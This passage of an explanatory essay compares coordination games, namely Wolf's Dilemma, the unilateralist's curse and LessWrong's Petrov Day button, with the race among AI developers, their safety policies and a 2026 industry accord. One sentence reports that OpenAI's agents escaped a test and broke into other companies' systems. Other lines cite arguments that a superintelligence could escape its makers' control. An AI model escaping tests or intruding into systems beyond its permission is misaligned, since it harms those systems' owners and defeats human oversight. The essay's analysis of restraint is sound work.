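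None of these designs combines twenty players, one round and a prize that depends on everyone cooperating. Their payoffs are also less generous than Wolf's, as the fourth column shows.

| Game | Players | How many must take the risk | How sure a player must be that enough others will | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's Dilemma | 20 | All | 10% | – |
| Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil | 14–16 | All | 50%, if the choice is between 7 and 1 | Varied at first, then 72% fell to the lowest effort |
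| Tyrolean schools | 5 | All | 58% | 14% took the risk |
| Kim and colleagues, 50% lottery | 20 | 17 | 50% | 43% took the risk |
| Kim and colleagues, 75% lottery | 20 | 17 | 75% | 29% took the risk |

The Tyrolean game has the same structure as Wolf's Dilemma, with two moves, one round and a prize that a single cautious player can spoil, but its groups are much smaller. Kim and colleagues use the same number of players as Wolf's Dilemma and also hide their choices from one another, but always allow at least three people to drop out. Wolf's Dilemma requires unanimity, which should make people more cautious than in Kim and colleagues' game, but its much larger prize should make them bolder. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

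Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's and concluded that failure to coordinate is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it. Researchers had found many ways to prevent it. Players did better when they kept the same partners, had more rounds to experiment, or started in a small group that grew slowly. Charging people to play and letting them exchange messages also helped. Messages worked better in games like Wolf's Dilemma than in the kind that Aumann had described.

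Wolf's players can't use most of these remedies, because each sits alone in a cubicle with one button and one turn. They do have one advantage from Devetag and Ortmann's list, a safe payment that is small compared with the prize. Because of this, many more of them could hold back than took the risk in the experiments, but all twenty would have to hold back for anyone to win the prize.

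## When one actor is enough: the unilateralist's curse and AI developers

A person who distrusts nobody can still ruin a group's restraint by misjudging what would be good for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm. It releases the particles, and the world's average temperature drops by almost 1°.

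The *unilateralist's curse* is that when any one member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's misjudgement tends to decide. In the model, everyone wants what is best for all. Each person estimates the value of the action, with an independent error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Overestimates are no more common than underestimates, but a single large enough overestimate leads someone to take a harmful action. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

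Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −1, and each person estimates that value with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly thinks the action is good only if their error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If everyone who thinks the action is good takes it, the chance that at least one person in a group of N acts is 1 − 0.841ᴺ.

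| People able to act | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

If twenty well-meaning people are each right 84% of the time, at least one of them will almost always do the harmful thing. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, a grazier named Thomas Austin, who thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm".

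### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group is no longer biased towards acting. They can do this by sharing their evidence, by correcting their estimates, or by deferring to a vote, a law or a chosen person even when they disagree.

To correct an estimate, you ask what the action would be worth if you were the most optimistic person in the group. In one of the paper's examples, where good and bad actions are equally common, a person who alone can act should do so on any estimate above zero. If two people can each act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for an estimate above 1. When four people follow this rule, the chance that somebody takes the harmful action in the table falls from 50% to about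 9%. They would still take an action with a true value of +1 about 94% of the time.

Deferring to the group can work even better. With five people and the same harmful action, the chances are as follows.

| How the five decide | Chance that the harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks it good acts | 58% |
| The tallest person decides for all | 16% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% |
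| They average their estimates | 1% |

Letting one person decide for the group removes the curse, even if that person is chosen only for being the tallest, because nobody else's mistake then matters. A more sensible solution is to decide together, as scientists have done. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and the pause lasted until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

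Daniel Ellsberg is an awkward case for the principle. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, so the principle seems to imply that he should have kept quiet. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this objection themselves and admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that admission.

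They answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that the imaginary vote on Ellsberg's leak could include the public. They also suggest that past societies were so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. The last answer is the most convincing, but it limits the principle to settings where little else discourages people from acting alone. The case for the principle is also stronger when a mistake is hard to undo, as it was with the rabbits.

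### Misjudgement and mistrust

In both Wolf's Dilemma and the unilateralist's curse, avoiding the bad outcome requires everyone to hold back, which gets harder as the group grows. But Wolf's players agree about the payoffs and push the button only because they don't trust each other to refrain, while the person who acts in the unilateralist's curse trusts the others but thinks they are wrong to hold back.

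Suppose you learn for certain that nobody else will act. In Wolf's Dilemma this settles the matter, and you refrain. In the curse it may have the opposite effect, since an optimist who hears that everyone else is holding back may conclude that the good deed is up to them. (A more careful optimist would wonder why nobody else wanted to do it.)

The remedies differ for the same reason. The players in Wolf's Dilemma need assurance about what the others will do. Pooling their judgements wouldn't help, because they already agree. The twentieth country already knows that the others won't release sulphates, so it needs a reason to doubt its own calculations.

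Misjudgement can still cause mistrust. If each of Wolf's classmates has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that pushing is best for everyone, the chance that all nineteen others refrain is under 4%. Refraining is then worth less than $40 on average, compared with $100 for pushing, so even a player who has made no mistake should push.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He had acted out of fear, as a player in Wolf's Dilemma might, but he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

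### The Petrov Day button

The forum LessWrong has tested group restraint on its own users. Petrov Day, 26 September, commemorates Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. In 2019 the forum's staff sent 125 trusted users personal codes that would take down its front page for a day. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed the red button on the page and eighteen of them entered codes, but none of those eighteen were among the 125.

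The next year the staff sent codes to 270 users, and the page went down. *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020* (Pace, 2020) includes the exchange that followed. A user named "petrov_day_admin_account" had told one code holder that the site would go down unless at least five selected users entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his code about seven minutes later.

The change from success to failure could have happened even if the users were just as trustworthy as before. If each code holder has a 1 in 400 chance of using the code, the chance that somebody uses it is about 27% in a group of 125 and about 49% in a group of 270.

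The staff presented the event as practice in not acting unilaterally, but some readers objected in 2019 that it had little to do with the curse. They argued that nobody seriously thought taking down the page would benefit everyone, so pressing the button was plain defection. A staff member replied that some people had been tempted for public-spirited reasons. One user had considered selling his code and putting the money to good use.

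The button wasn't Wolf's Dilemma either, because it offered no safe $100. If you feared somebody else would take the page down, you gained nothing by doing it first. The 2019 event mainly tested whether the staff could pick 125 people who wouldn't vandalise the site. The 2020 failure was closer to the curse, since the user who entered his code thought he was saving the page. But a hoax had fooled him, whereas the errors in the model are honest ones. He also said he had regarded the whole thing as a game.

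Later years were just as mixed:

- In 2021 the staff shared the event with another forum, and none of 200 code holders took down either site. *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) adds that only 30 of the 100 LessWrong users had opened the email.
- In 2022 the button was anonymous and became available first to users with the most karma, the forum's points for well-received writing. As the comments on Ruby (2022), in *Petrov Day Retrospective*, explain, the page went down once because a bug let in users with no karma, and again after the threshold had dropped to 200.
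- In 2023 the staff asked users which of four virtues mattered most on Petrov Day, then offered people a link that would let them choose the next year's virtue for everybody. Some clicked it. This came nearest to the curse, because the users really did disagree about what was best.

The 2024 event was the closest to Wolf's Dilemma. *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) describes two teams of five "generals", each of whom could launch an attack alone and had some incentive to do so. The two sides could talk, and they promised to tell each other if anyone launched. Nobody launched. One of the two players who reported missile warnings wrote that once a launch could not stay secret and people had staked their reputations on honest reports, "the game was essentially over". The promises seem to have helped, but so did luck, because the organisers happened to cancel an earlier round for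 which the same player had left instructions with a roughly 40% chance of producing a false alarm.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

Companies and governments that could build much more powerful AI also have to decide whether to hold back when others might not. Writers on the subject usually call this a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (another name for a stag hunt) rather than Wolf's Dilemma. The comparison with Wolf's buttons is therefore an analogy, and how well it fits depends on how developers rank the possible outcomes.

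| View of the race | One developer's outcomes, best first | Why race? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race alone, all hold back, all race, hold back alone | To win, and for fear of losing | Penalties for racing |
| Wolf's Dilemma | All hold back, race alone or with others, hold back alone | Fear that others will | Assurance about others |
| Unilateralist's curse | Developers disagree about which is best | A belief that it will do good | Pooling judgements |
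| Any builder destroys everyone | All hold back, then everything else equally bad | No reason, for anyone who accepts this | Evidence of the danger |

News reports tend to assume that AI developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* uses the same label. But both of the facts Axios gives are also true of Wolf's Dilemma. A Prisoner's Dilemma also requires that a developer would rather race alone than have everyone hold back.

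Some developers may well prefer that. The winner could earn enormous profits or secure a military lead that no rival could match. People who think the danger is small, or that they would handle it better than their rivals, may think a general slowdown would deprive everyone of cures and wealth. For them, a promise by all the others to stop is a chance to get ahead.

Suppose a developer values winning alone twice as much as everyone holding back, and values a catastrophe at zero. It will prefer to race alone if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. If it values winning alone only 10% more, the chance has to be below about 9%. Two developers with the same ambitions can therefore be in different games, one in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other in Wolf's Dilemma, because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. The unilateralist's curse then applies, since the developer who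 most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments, at least, should prefer joint restraint. The usual case for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, a rival nuclear power might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower the world's armies would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it at home could escape democratic checks. They conclude that countries would race only if they believed that others would, and that inspections could remove that reason to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead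 countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against people who expect a decisive advantage, but less well against a company that expects a good product and a six-month lead, because a modest advantage doesn't bring the same dangers. Katzke and Futerman also expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. That looks doubtful now that commercial companies are leading the race and, by Axios's estimate, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI.

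Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the bleakest view in the table. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody could control a superintelligence built with anything like present methods. In Wolf's Dilemma, this would mean that the pusher loses the guaranteed $100 and one push leaves everybody with nothing. Refraining then becomes a dominant move, because it pays $1,000 if everyone refrains and never pays less than pushing. Even a player who was almost sure that somebody else would push would have no reason to push too. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the remaining danger comes from developers who don't believe them, so persuading the most optimistic developer matters more than assurances between rivals.

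### What developers have said and signed

In public, people at the leading companies talk like players in Wolf's Dilemma who would hold back if they could be sure the others would. Axios reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest". In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

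Such statements are weak evidence, for the reason Aumann gave about promises to cooperate. A company that secretly wanted to race alone would also call for a general pause, because it would like its rivals to slow down. Actions that set a company back are stronger evidence. Altman said that OpenAI had paused its own training after its agents escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems. That was real restraint, and OpenAI didn't wait for anyone else, though it had an urgent problem of its own to fix.

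The companies' written safety policies have also made restraint depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

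These clauses protect a company from holding back while another pushes the button. They also allow one careless release to loosen safeguards at other companies. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this loosening, but if several companies each stay only slightly more protective than the least careful one, they could still all end up with weak safeguards.

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026), it is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside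 auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Outside auditors could give rivals some of the assurance that Wolf's classmates lack, if the rivals learn what the auditors find. But the accord does not commit the companies to holding back. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor can confirm that a company follows its safety procedures while the company builds its next model as fast as it can. All six companies are also American, so the accord does nothing to settle their fears about China.

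### Where the analogy fits badly

Unlike the players in Wolf's Dilemma, AI developers are not equals. A company years behind the leaders can't undo the benefit of their restraint by racing, so the number of players who matter may be small. With Wolf's payoffs and only five players, refraining makes sense if each of the others is at least 56% likely to refrain, compared with 88.6% with twenty players. But the leader gives up more by stopping than a company that is already behind.

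Developers can also see one another's new products, and large data centres are hard to hide, so a company can hold back and change course if a rival doesn't. They see much less of what happens inside rival companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, could find hidden security flaws in widely used software before the company revealed this in April 2026, when the model was still unreleased.

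Because developers make these choices repeatedly, one betrayal need not ruin everything, and a company that breaks an agreement can expect the others to respond. Repetition helps only while the others still have time to respond. If one advance gave a company a lasting lead, the choice just before it would be much more like the single ten-second choice in Wolf's Dilemma.

Unlike Hofstadter's players, who each face a single button, developers can cooperate in small steps. They can delay a release by a month, spend more on safety tests or agree to limit one dangerous capability, then see whether others reciprocate before risking more. The payoffs can also change. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described by UChicago Harris (2026), suggests that incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers put speed or safety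 first. A government that made racing less profitable could turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something closer to Wolf's Dilemma, where developers would hold back if they were assured that the others would too.
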